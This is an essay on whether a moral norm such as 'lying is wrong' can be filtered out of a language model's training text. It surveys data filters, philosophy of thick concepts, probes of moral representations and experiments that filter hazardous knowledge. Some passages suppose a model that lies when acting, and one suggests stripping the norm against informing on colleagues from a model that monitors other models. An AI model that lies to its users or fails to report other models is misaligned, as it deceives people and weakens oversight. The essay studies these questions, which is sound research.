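# Can a Moral Value Be Removed from a Language Model's Training Text?

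## What it would mean to remove a value from training text

A language model is a program that learns to continue text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing, called the pretraining corpus. The model learns grammar and geography from this writing, and also what people approve of and condemn. Removing a value from the training text means removing whatever teaches that value from the corpus, training a model on the rest, and checking whether the model still has the value.

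A moral norm is a standard that marks some kind of conduct as right or wrong. "Lying is wrong" is a moral norm, and honesty is the value behind it. This norm is a good test case because everyone knows it and it appears almost everywhere people write about one another, though nobody has a list of those places.

### How a model learns, and where a filter comes in

During pretraining, the model works through the corpus token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), assigning a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge.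 Nobody has to label any of the text as moral instruction, yet *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds moral distinctions in base models, before any later training. Removal therefore has to begin with the corpus.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then reward the answers that human raters prefer and penalise the others. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training brings them out in a form people can use. But post-training also teaches norms. A developer who rewards honest answers teaches the model honesty, even if honesty was removed from the pretraining text. Anyone testing a removal therefore has to test the base model or remove the value from the post-training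 data as well.

A filter is a procedure that removes text from the corpus before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design, built to remove text about biology with possible uses in weapons. The filter first checks each document against a word list, because this takes little compute, and most documents pass without further review. Documents with two or more listed terms go to a classifier, a model much smaller than the language model, trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to be about the target topic. The filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Rathi and Radford instead label individual tokens, so their filter can remove an offending phrase and keep the rest of the page.

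Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the target text that it removes, and precision is the share of the removed text that was a target. Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus of a million condemn lying. A filter removes 12,000 documents, and 9,000 of them condemn lying. Its recall is 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%, and its precision is 9,000 out of 12,000, or 75%. If a lower classifier threshold makes the filter remove 40,000 documents, including 9,900 of the targets, recall rises to 99% and precision falls to just under 25%. The filter then removes 30,100 documents that don't condemn lying and still misses 100 that do.

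O'Brien and colleagues accepted that kind of trade-off and chose to over-filter because they worried about missing target documents. Real corpora hold hundreds of millions of documents or more, so a miss rate of 1% can leave far more than a hundred of them in place. The example also assumes a known total of 10,000 target documents. In practice nobody knows the total, so researchers have to estimate recall from a labelled sample.

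In unlearning, the developer alters a model that has already learned from the full corpus, usually by further training, so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Developers are drawn to this approach because retraining a large model from scratch can be prohibitively expensive, although a model retrained without the data remains the usual standard for judging the result. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that the word "unlearning" now covers two goals, removing the influence of data from a model and keeping certain content out of its output. They warn that people who confuse the two will misjudge what the methods can do.

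### Four things that "removal" might mean

Somebody who claims to have removed "lying is wrong" from a model might mean any of the following.

1. The model cannot state the norm. Ask it whether lying is wrong, or have it finish the sentence "Telling lies is", and no condemnation comes.
2. It does not know that people hold the norm. Given a story in which a woman finds out that her brother invented his illness, it fails to predict that she will be angry.
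3. It does not use the norm when it judges cases. Given two versions of a car sale, identical except that in one the seller lies about the brakes, it rates them alike.
4. It does not act on the norm. Where a false statement would help it finish a task, nothing about the wrongness of lying holds it back.

("Know" and "judge" are shorthand for patterns in a model's output and in what researchers can measure inside it.)

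A model can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. If a developer uses post-training to make a model decline all moral questions, it will no longer state that lying is wrong, but it may still predict the sister's anger and rate the dishonest sale as the worse one. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) make the general point in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that refusal alone does not establish removal. A crude word-list filter could produce a similar result. A model that has rarely seen the words "lie" and "liar" might have trouble with the sentence but still judge the seller much as an unfiltered model would, because it has read many stories about swindlers.

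A historian can explain that a gentleman of a certain period had to answer an insult with a challenge to a duel, and can predict who will fight whom, without thinking that anyone ought to have fought. A model could likewise predict accurately that people resent lies without this affecting its own moral judgments. There is some evidence that real models partly separate knowledge about morality from moral judgment. According to *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), models can distinguish moral matters from other matters, yet deleting the internal signal for this distinction weakens their moral judgments only a little.

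Acting on a value is the least closely connected to the rest. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found only a weak match between the values models report and the ones they act on, and *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. So a model might condemn the seller but lie about the brakes when put in the seller's place.

The reverse case is harder to test, because a model without a norm of honesty could still tell the truth most of the time. A model asked for the capital of France will answer "Paris" because that is how such text usually continues, and no norm of honesty is needed to explain the answer. False statements are not always lies, either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines dishonesty as making assertions contrary to what a system internally "believes", and distinguishes it from incompetence,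 where the system never formed an accurate belief. To show that a model lied, a tester therefore first has to show that it had formed an accurate belief.

The strong claim about removal, that a model neither knows the norm nor judges by it, combines two of these meanings, and one may be harder to achieve than the other. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but may not work on propensities, such as "aligning with a particular set of principles". The knowledge that people condemn lying is hardly confined to a small subset of documents, and judging by the norm is a propensity. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, "lying is wrong" would be among the hardest things to filter out.

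### Missed evidence and indirect evidence

Suppose the base model still rates the dishonest sale as worse after training on the filtered text. It could have learned this from the remaining text in two ways.

Missed evidence is text that plainly condemns lying but gets past the filter. It may avoid every word on the filter's list ("he looked me in the eye and made the whole thing up, the coward"). It may be in a language that the classifier handles badly, or take up one line of a long page about gardening. Rathi and Radford recall a case of this kind from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its developers trained it on English documents, a few of which contained a stray French phrase, and the model learned some basic French.

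The other is indirect evidence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on grammar, uses the term for sentences that do not directly contain a phenomenon but have properties that are informative about it. For the norm against lying, the candidates would be passages about broken promises, cheating at cards, or how long it takes to trust someone again. None of these condemns a lie, but a reader who had never met the norm might still work it out from them. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) raises the same worry about dangerous facts. Even if a developer redacts every statement of a fact, descriptions of standard laboratory protocols may still hint at it.

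Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, latent information and higher-order concepts to explain why removal can fail. Observed information appears explicitly in the training data. Latent information does not, but a model can derive it from patterns it has learned. Higher-order concepts, such as "justice", combine the two. Deleting data directly removes only observed information, so a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may still produce a particular number after every occurrence of it has been deleted.

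Their Spiderman example is closer to a norm. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image generator's training data still leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form as well may well eliminate Spiderman, but also far more than anyone intended. Whoever builds a filter for lying must also choose where to stop. They have to decide whether a perjury statute counts as direct evidence, and whether a novel does if its villain forges letters and comes to a bad end. Those decisions determine in advance which texts the filter will be considered to have missed.

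The two explanations lead to opposite conclusions from the same result. If the model learned to condemn the sale from evidence the filter missed, the result shows that the filter was inadequate. A better filter might have succeeded, and the experiment leaves open whether a model could learn the norm from other text. If the model learned it from indirect evidence, a more accurate filter will not help. The developer would have to widen the target, from lies to promises and from promises to trust, until the corpus no longer described human life very well. The norm's survival would then show that the rest of what people write implies it. The model's answers look the same in both cases, so a tester has to examine the corpus to tell which explanation is right.

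High recall does not guarantee that a model won't learn the value. Rathi and Radford note that models which learn efficiently might pick something up from just a few mislabelled examples, so the hundred documents left over in the numerical example could be enough. Linguists face an easier version of this problem when they use filtered-corpus training, which removes a grammatical phenomenon from the training data and then tests whether the model generalises to it anyway. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes this as the usual way to study how models acquire grammar. Dai and colleagues could use hand-written rules to find the direct evidence for each grammatical pattern, but no comparable rule identifies condemnations of lying.

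The test can also supply the norm. A question such as "Was it wrong of her to lie?" gives the model a hint by pairing "wrong" with "lie". Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with unlearning, where a prompt can make a model behave as if it had never lost the knowledge.

### Why anyone would want this

One motive for removing a value from training text is to shape what a model values, which developers already try to do. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, including honesty. They expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because of the role of human text in its training. If training text has that much influence, changing it is an obvious way to try to shape a model's values. Anthropic has done this by adding text. It trained Claude on generated documents that resembled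 ordinary pretraining text, some of them about the constitution, and reports that alignment improved and that the gain lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Removing a value would be the reverse. Honesty is only a familiar example here, and no sensible developer would start with it. A more likely target might be the norm against informing on colleagues, in a model whose job is to monitor other models.

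The other motive is to find out whether a model would reach a norm that nobody taught it. If a model condemned lying after training on text with no condemnation of lying, that would suggest the norm follows from other things people write about, such as their need to rely on one another. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans similarly proposes training a model only on text from before a given date to see whether it can reinvent later scientific ideas.

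The two motives require different levels of thoroughness. The developer with the monitoring model can tolerate some missed evidence as long as the model informs on its colleagues when it should. If the norm comes back, the removal has failed, and it makes little difference which text brought it back. The experimenter is studying indirect evidence, so missed evidence spoils the result. If a few sermons against lying remain in the corpus, the experimenter can't claim that the model learned that lying is wrong without them.

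## How a moral norm is carried in ordinary text

Sermons are only a small part of the text an experimenter would have to remove to eliminate the norm against lying. English prose carries this norm in at least seven ways, most of which don't involve anyone saying that lying is wrong. Here is an invented sentence for each.

- Explicit statement: "It is wrong to tell lies, even small ones."
- Verdict on a case: "It was rotten of Paul to tell her the flat had already gone."
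- Words that describe and condemn at once: "Her deceitful cousin had betrayed her."
- Presupposition: "At least he didn't lie to you about it."
- Excuse or apology: "I'm sorry I said I was ill. I couldn't face your mother."
- Law and penalty: "A witness who knowingly gives false evidence faces up to five years in prison."
- Story outcome: "By spring nobody in the valley would buy a horse from him, or believe him about the weather."

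The sentence about the horse dealer mentions neither lying nor wrongness, but a reader who has followed him through three chapters of doctored pedigrees understands it as a punishment. The sentence beginning "At least" doesn't condemn anybody, but it makes sense only to someone who assumes that a lie would have made matters worse. The apology also implies disapproval, since people rarely apologise for things that nobody minds.

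### Words that describe and condemn at once

Calling someone deceitful both describes their behavior and criticizes it. Philosophers call such concepts thick. Standard examples include cruel, selfish, tactful and courageous. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate a thing but barely describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams's 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, though R. M. Hare had drawn much the same distinction in 1952.

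If the description in a word like "deceitful" can be separated from the condemnation, someone building a filter could remove the condemnation and keep the information by replacing the word throughout the corpus with something neutral, such as "inclined to make others believe what he thinks false". Some philosophers, including Hare, think this kind of separation is possible at least in principle. Others, including Williams and Hilary Putnam, hold that evaluation and description cannot be separated in a thick concept.

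An argument John McDowell made in 1981 bears on the editor's plan. He thinks no neutral description covers exactly the things to which people apply a thick term. If one did, an outsider with no feeling for why people use the term could learn the description and apply the term correctly to new cases, which McDowell thinks is impossible. Deceit seems to support his view. A poker player who bluffs, a magician and a friend planning a surprise party all try to make people believe something false, but few of us would call any of them deceitful. Sorting such cases requires some idea of what people mind about deceit.

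A language model is in a position similar to the outsider's, because it is trained to predict the next word. If McDowell is right, a model that uses "deceitful" correctly has learned something about why people object to deceit, even if no passage in its training text explained it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of this proves the two parts are inseparable. Stephan Burton, for instance, proposed that a thick term means roughly "bad in a certain way" because of some particular instance of the behaviour it describes. On this view the parts are distinct, but the description alone doesn't determine which cases the term covers. This defends the philosophical claim that the parts are separable, but it does little to help the editor, whose neutral paraphrase would still apply to the magician. McDowell's outsider lacks knowledge of the norm, and someone can have that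 knowledge without agreeing with the norm, as the historian of duelling shows.

Philosophers also dispute whether the condemnation is part of a thick word's meaning or only of the way people usually use it. If it is only usage, a filter could keep the word and remove the passages that use it to condemn. One test is whether a speaker can cancel the evaluation, for example by calling an act rude and then adding that they mean nothing negative by it. Willemsen and Reuter tried this on ordinary speakers in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*. According to their summary in The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the evaluation was harder to cancel than the usage view predicts, but the results didn't fit the rival view either. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* adds that statistics about which words occur together in large corpora help to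 predict how easily people can cancel the evaluation. The neighbouring words therefore indicate at least part of the evaluation, and a language model learns from them.

Deleting the thin words instead, such as "wrong", "immoral" and "ought", wouldn't help much, because the remaining text would still contain condemnations in thick terms such as "liar". It would read like the literature of the "hypertraditional" society Williams imagined, which thinks about ethics only in thick terms and doesn't use "good" or "bad". Many philosophers doubt that such a society is possible, because they think nobody can grasp a thick concept such as treachery without already grasping good and bad. If they are right, the filter would be even less effective, because anyone who understood the remaining thick words would still have the concepts of good and bad.

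### What a filter could find, and at what price

Explicit statements of a norm are the easiest to remove. A classifier should catch most of them, and removing them would take out little beyond some sermons, children's books, advice pages and moral philosophy. A word list built around "wrong" and "immoral" would miss some, because people also state rules in thick terms, which describe and evaluate at once, as in "Be honest". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* cites Rosalind Hursthouse's view that even toddlers can follow a rule like "Be kind to your brother".

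Laws against perjury, fraud and misrepresentation are also easy to find, because they have their own vocabulary and appear in recognisable documents. Removing those documents would take out much of the corpus's law and court reporting. Statutes are also ambiguous evidence of a moral norm, since governments penalise illegal parking as well as perjury, and a reader who had only the statutes might think the two were the same kind of offence.

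Verdicts on particular cases are harder to filter out. A text may describe Paul's lie on one page and say "it was rotten of him" on the next, so the filter has to connect the two. Deleting every document that contains such a verdict would remove advice columns, political journalism and most gossip.

Before a filter can remove thick words, somebody has to compile a list of them. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, say that philosophers and linguists have lacked a reliable way to identify evaluative concepts. They propose looking at which adjectives people modify with "truly" and "really", words that often bring out an evaluation. That might help to separate "courageous" from "narrow", but it wouldn't show how a word is used in a given sentence. "Her voice betrayed no emotion" has nothing to do with treachery, and neither "an honest mistake"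 nor "to be honest" is about honesty in the relevant sense. A thorough list would also include "lie", "trick", "cheat", "fake", "sincere" and perhaps "trust". Without these words, English has no ordinary way to report that one person misled another. A filter that deleted only the listed words would leave the neighbouring text, which helps to reveal the evaluation.

Presuppositions and apologies often contain no condemning word. In "At least he didn't lie to you", the phrase "at least" implies that lying is bad, but it is too common to filter out. "Admitted", "confessed" and "came clean" raise the same problem, since scientists, for example, often admit things that have nothing to do with lying. A large language model used as the classifier could probably spot many of these sentences, but running one over a whole corpus would be expensive.

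Stories are the hardest text to filter. Removing every plot in which a lie ends badly would remove *Othello*, *Pinocchio* and much of detective fiction. Fiction is also inconsistent about lying, since Odysseus lies his way home and the audience is on his side.

The forms that a filter finds most easily are generally ones English could do without. The main exception is thick words, many of which are easy to find but essential to the language. A developer who filters out only statements, verdicts and statutes removes the most quotable evidence of the norm but leaves most of the other evidence in the text.

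### What models pick up from such text

Word embeddings, the simplest models that learn from text, give each word a position in a space of many dimensions, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) used a separate set of embeddings for each decade of English books from 1800 to 1999. They took lists of virtue words and vice words from a dictionary made for moral psychology and computed the average position of each list. Then they measured which average a word such as "slavery" was nearer to. To test the method, they held out each listed word in turn, and with the 1990s embeddings, 90% of these words were nearer the correct average.

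In the early nineteenth century, the word "slavery" lay near the border between virtue and vice. Over the next two hundred years it moved towards vice, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War, while "democracy" moved towards virtue.

The method seems to measure something broader than morality, though. The nouns that moved most strongly towards vice include "cheerfulness", "seriousness" and "candour", and it is unlikely that English readers came to disapprove of candour. Xie and colleagues also removed nothing from their corpus, so open denunciations of slavery contributed to the results. They do show that a model that doesn't represent sentences can learn whether a word is viewed as good or bad from the words that appear near it.

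Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for moral evaluation inside BERT, an early Google language model that learned from books and English Wikipedia. They chose 54 good, bad and neutral verbs, including "help", "steal" and "lie", and put each into ten questions, such as "Should I lie?" and "Is it okay to lie?". A version of BERT adapted to represent whole sentences turned each question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the researchers averaged the ten vectors for each verb. They then used principal component analysis to find the single direction, *m*, along which the 54 averages differed most. The moral score of a phrase with vector *u* is *u · m*, which measures how far the phrase lies along that direction. They rescaled the scores so that "killing people" scored −1.

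To see whether people would agree with the model's scores, the researchers put 117 yes-or-no questions to 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online participants from ten countries. The correlation between the model's scores and the human answers was 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The model gave "killing time" a mildly positive 0.4. It gave "eating meat" −0.6, almost as bad as "eating humans", although the online participants rated eating meat at 0.8.

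The direction accounted for only about a quarter of the variation among the verbs. When Schramowski and colleagues started from random verbs, the agreement with people was moderate at best and sometimes vanished. They had found the direction partly because they already knew how people judge the verbs they started from. "Lie" was one of those verbs, so its score is not an independent test. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated the procedure in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They got correlations of 0.74 to 0.86, but only with models that had received extra training on sentence meaning. When they averaged the word vectors of an ordinary English model, the correlation was −0.13. They also found that the scores depend heavily on individual words and go wrong on negation, which is a serious weakness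 in a tool that has to tell lying from not lying.

The evidence from newer models is better. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* uses a psychological theory that divides moral concern into five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). The researchers gave each model about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and recorded its internal activity. They then computed a direction for each foundation. The direction for care, for example, is the average activity on care scenarios minus the average on the others. They tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, all five directions separated the posts better than chance, though sometimes only slightly.

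These distinctions existed before post-training, which changed their strength. The separation for care grew in Llama-3.1-8B, while the separations for all five foundations shrank in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding one of the directions to a model's activity also shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire, in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

Honesty is not one of the five foundations. A lie might count as cheating, which the theory puts under fairness, or as betrayal, which it puts under loyalty. The study therefore shows that models learn to distinguish broad families of moral concern from pretraining on ordinary text, but not that they represent any single norm separately.

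### One circuit for many kinds of judgment

A model might judge a lie with machinery specific to morality, or with the same machinery it uses for non-moral judgments. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini tested these possibilities on 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, half of them base models. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, so that one version is better than the other. One moral pair contrasts "comforting a crying child at the playground" with "mocking" the same child. Other pairs concern prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, such as trimming or hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion. A third group describes better and worse things without judging anyone. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers kept 227: 80 moral,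 107 of the other normative kinds and 40 descriptive.

Each model then continued a phrase ending in "is morally" or just "is". To score each version, the researchers added up the probabilities of words such as "acceptable" and subtracted those of words such as "wrong". They took the difference between the two versions' scores as the model's preference.

They next looked at attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output on the better phrase, and measured how far the verdict moved. They had already used a separate set of pairs to pick out ten heads per model that stood out on moral verdicts. If these heads were specific to moral judgment, they should account for a larger share of the total effect on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or hedges. Their share was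 no larger on moral pairs, and the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it.

The models also relied on these heads. Disabling the ten heads removed 23% of the preference on moral pairs with the word "morally" and 18% on those without it. It removed slightly more on the other normative pairs. On 400 scenarios from an existing set of moral test cases, disabling the heads removed 37 to 39% of the difference the models showed between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3%.

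Even "normative" may be too narrow a name for the circuit. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share for phrases about winning or losing a village raffle, which involves no right or wrong conduct. The circuit seems to respond to good and bad in general, and somewhat more strongly to phrases about people.

The models can nevertheless identify which standard is involved. When they completed "is a matter of", they favoured the annotators' category 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers identified a direction associated with moral words and either removed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. The preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models, while the preference on other pairs fell by less or not at all.

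Liga and colleagues removed the information that a matter is moral without removing any particular moral belief, so that figure is not the share of a model's morality that somebody could remove. A model can lose most of that information and still prefer comforting the child, because the verdict hardly depends on it. For someone building a filter, this suggests that text about morality as a subject may matter less than text in which people do good and bad things. But the result comes from altering finished models, and a model that never learned the category might behave differently. The test phrases are also short, and the verdicts are single words. When the models chose between two options labelled A and B, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models.

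Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that moral judgment in language models overlaps with judgments unrelated to conduct, such as judgments of grammar. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very bad to very good and made four versions of each, from faultless to full of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the correlation in the open model Qwen2.5 7B was 0.46. The model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no grammatical errors.

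Closed models judged grammar and morality separately, but several tended to rate an object as worth less when the sentence also described a wrong. Their moral ratings hardly changed with grammar or price. Base models had the same overlap between morality and price in their internal activity. Cho and colleagues suspect that one cause is the word "good", which people apply to deeds, sentences and watches.

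### Does a shared mechanism make a norm inseparable?

These results don't show that removing one norm must damage the rest. A court tries theft and trespass with the same judges and procedure, but parliament can repeal the law of trespass without closing the court. The circuit that Liga and colleagues describe may work similarly. Its heads respond to the words that differ between two phrases and help produce a verdict, but the information that mocking a child is bad may come from what the model has learned about mocking. A model trained on text that never condemns lying could have the same circuit but no negative association with lies for it to use.

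Cho and colleagues provide more direct evidence against the inference. They reversed the moral direction inside three models while the models rated grammar and prices. These ratings improved, when they should have become worse if the kinds of value were inseparable. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between estimated and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and ratings of unrelated matters such as the size of animals stayed about the same. Moral ratings got worse, as intended, but their correlation with human judgments fell only from 0.92 to 0.68, so a good deal of moral judgment survived. The intervention also targeted morality as a whole, and nobody in either study tried to remove honesty while leaving kindness in place.

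*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports different directions for loyalty and fairness, but a map of a finished model doesn't reveal which texts produced them. Separate directions therefore don't show that a model learned the values from separate texts either. A model could have a separate direction for honesty and still have learned honesty from stories about broken promises.

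Because the circuit is shared, a filter aimed at one norm will probably leave the general ability to evaluate intact. A model can learn that ability from restaurant reviews and etiquette columns. Unless the filter is drastic, the model will also learn that people who believe a lie can lose money, miss trains or marry the wrong person. Testing whether it combines the two and generalises to condemning the lie requires training a model on the filtered text, as linguists have done with grammar, rather than erasing a concept from a trained model.

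Xie and colleagues measured "slavery" against the same list of virtue and vice words in every decade, and its position changed. A model could apparently learn much the same moral vocabulary from English prose of different periods, but a different judgment of slavery. This gives someone building a filter some encouragement. But slavery had defenders who wrote books, while lying in general has had very few. There is no decade of English prose from which a model could learn that people don't mind lying.

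## Experiments that filter out factual knowledge

Several groups have trained models on filtered text and then tested what the models failed to learn. Most of the thorough experiments removed scientific knowledge. This is the most favorable case for removal, because the researchers could specify fairly precisely what to remove and use an exam to check whether the model had still learned it.

### Dropping whole documents

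O'Brien and colleagues wanted to train models with ordinary knowledge of biology but without the knowledge relevant to weapons. They defined what to remove using WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam, and a matching collection of 24,453 scientific papers. To make a list of words for screening documents, they used a large language model to extract scientific terms that seldom occur in general text from about 15,000 of the papers. Nearly 92% of the documents in the training corpus contained too few of these terms to need further review.

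Almost all the labelled examples for training the classifier were scientific papers, but the same facts appear on the web in news stories, lecture notes and exam questions. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those forms, and added about 75,000 web documents labelled by another model.

The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that contain listed terms. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter differs only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, which include more instructive and specialised text. In that stage, the classifier was applied to the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. All the models, filtered or not, had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Even the most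 compute-intensive version of the filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the exam. The multiple-choice version keeps 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models answered correctly from the options alone. The fill-in version has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the model the options together. Instead, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing still scores 25% on both versions. For comparison, they used MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

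| Model | Multiple choice | Fill-in | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The strong filter removed all the knowledge that the fill-in questions can detect, but only about two fifths of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on multiple choice. Some of the remaining advantage may come from exam technique, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect played a part in a related result. Some may also come from inference, since a model trained on ordinary biology can rule out an implausible option when given all four. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it scored above 50% on the original exam, so the filter had a modest amount of knowledge to prevent.

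Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a wider target, knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered accuracy on questions about this hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over guessing shrank by a third. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge didn't drop significantly.

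To choose their filter, Chen and colleagues built classifiers by six methods and compared most of them on test documents written by a language model, some harmful and some harmless. The best classifier, a large model given written instructions about what to flag, scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94. The large model cost too much to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check on what the small one had flagged. Models trained on the doubly checked corpus did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained with no filtering, although filtering with the small classifier by itself had worked. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented test documents, and that harm is hard to define in a set of instructions. If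 a few paragraphs of instructions could not define weapons knowledge well enough, they will probably do no better with disapproval of lying.

### Teaching the model again, and telling it the answer

A model trained without a subject may still learn it quickly. In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the finished model, or train it further, on the kind of material the filter removed and measure how soon the ability comes back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the hazard-related papers for 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning for more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after pretraining.

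The suppression method in that comparison, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal activity whenever the target subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the suppression but had no such effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if the knowledge was absent rather than blocked.

Filtering gives no protection when somebody puts the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues built 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, as the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking did interfere with the models' use of the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination protected a model that the researchers had both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

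O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether adding false information would work better than filtering alone. They had a language model rewrite the hazard-related papers with the facts wrong and mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing gain over filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores on the exam. They suspect that biology-like text, even when false, made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. This result is relevant to any plan to drown out a moral norm by adding text that contradicts it, because essays in praise of lying would still teach a model that people have moral opinions about lying.

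### Removing words instead of pages

If an article about hydroponic farming mentions food poisoning once, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the article or keep the medical content. Rathi and Radford avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens. They aimed to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology, the most closely related subject.

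The researchers first needed labels for individual tokens. None existed, so they made them using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. One language model described the features of an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and another sorted the descriptions, identifying 600 medical features. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these features. Neighbouring tokens then count if they activate at least one, and the procedure repeats until no more tokens qualify. Including neighbours lets the filter remove the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter".

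Running that procedure over an entire corpus would take far too much computation, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample of 8.2 million tokens and trained a small classifier on the result. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because the words after "virus" may show whether the passage is about illness or computers.

They then tried two ways of handling the marked tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the medical words as context but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a blank marker replaces each medical word, so the model never sees the word. Removal damages the surrounding sentence more but leaves less for the model to learn from.

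Both the token filter and a document filter can be set to remove more or less text. Across these settings, the token filter did less damage to biology for the same damage to medicine. The gap was widest in the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford measured the gap by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. It would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the token-filtered model, and about a thirtieth of that used to train the document-filtered model.

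Measuring text prediction somewhat overstates the success of a method that intervenes directly on prediction, so the researchers also tested the models on questions. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical questions, and their written answers were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

The slowdown grew steadily with model size, from 61 million parameters upwards. Larger unfiltered models learn much more medicine, and filtered models fall further behind them. A larger model can also learn more from any medical text that gets past the filter, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if more capable models need only a few such samples. They want tests on models above 7 billion parameters.

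When they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter removed far more text, because a large enough model can still learn the harmless material from what is left. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as one trained on labels for each token. So the method can work with a poor classifier if the developer is willing to discard a lot of good text and train a bigger model on the rest.

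### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

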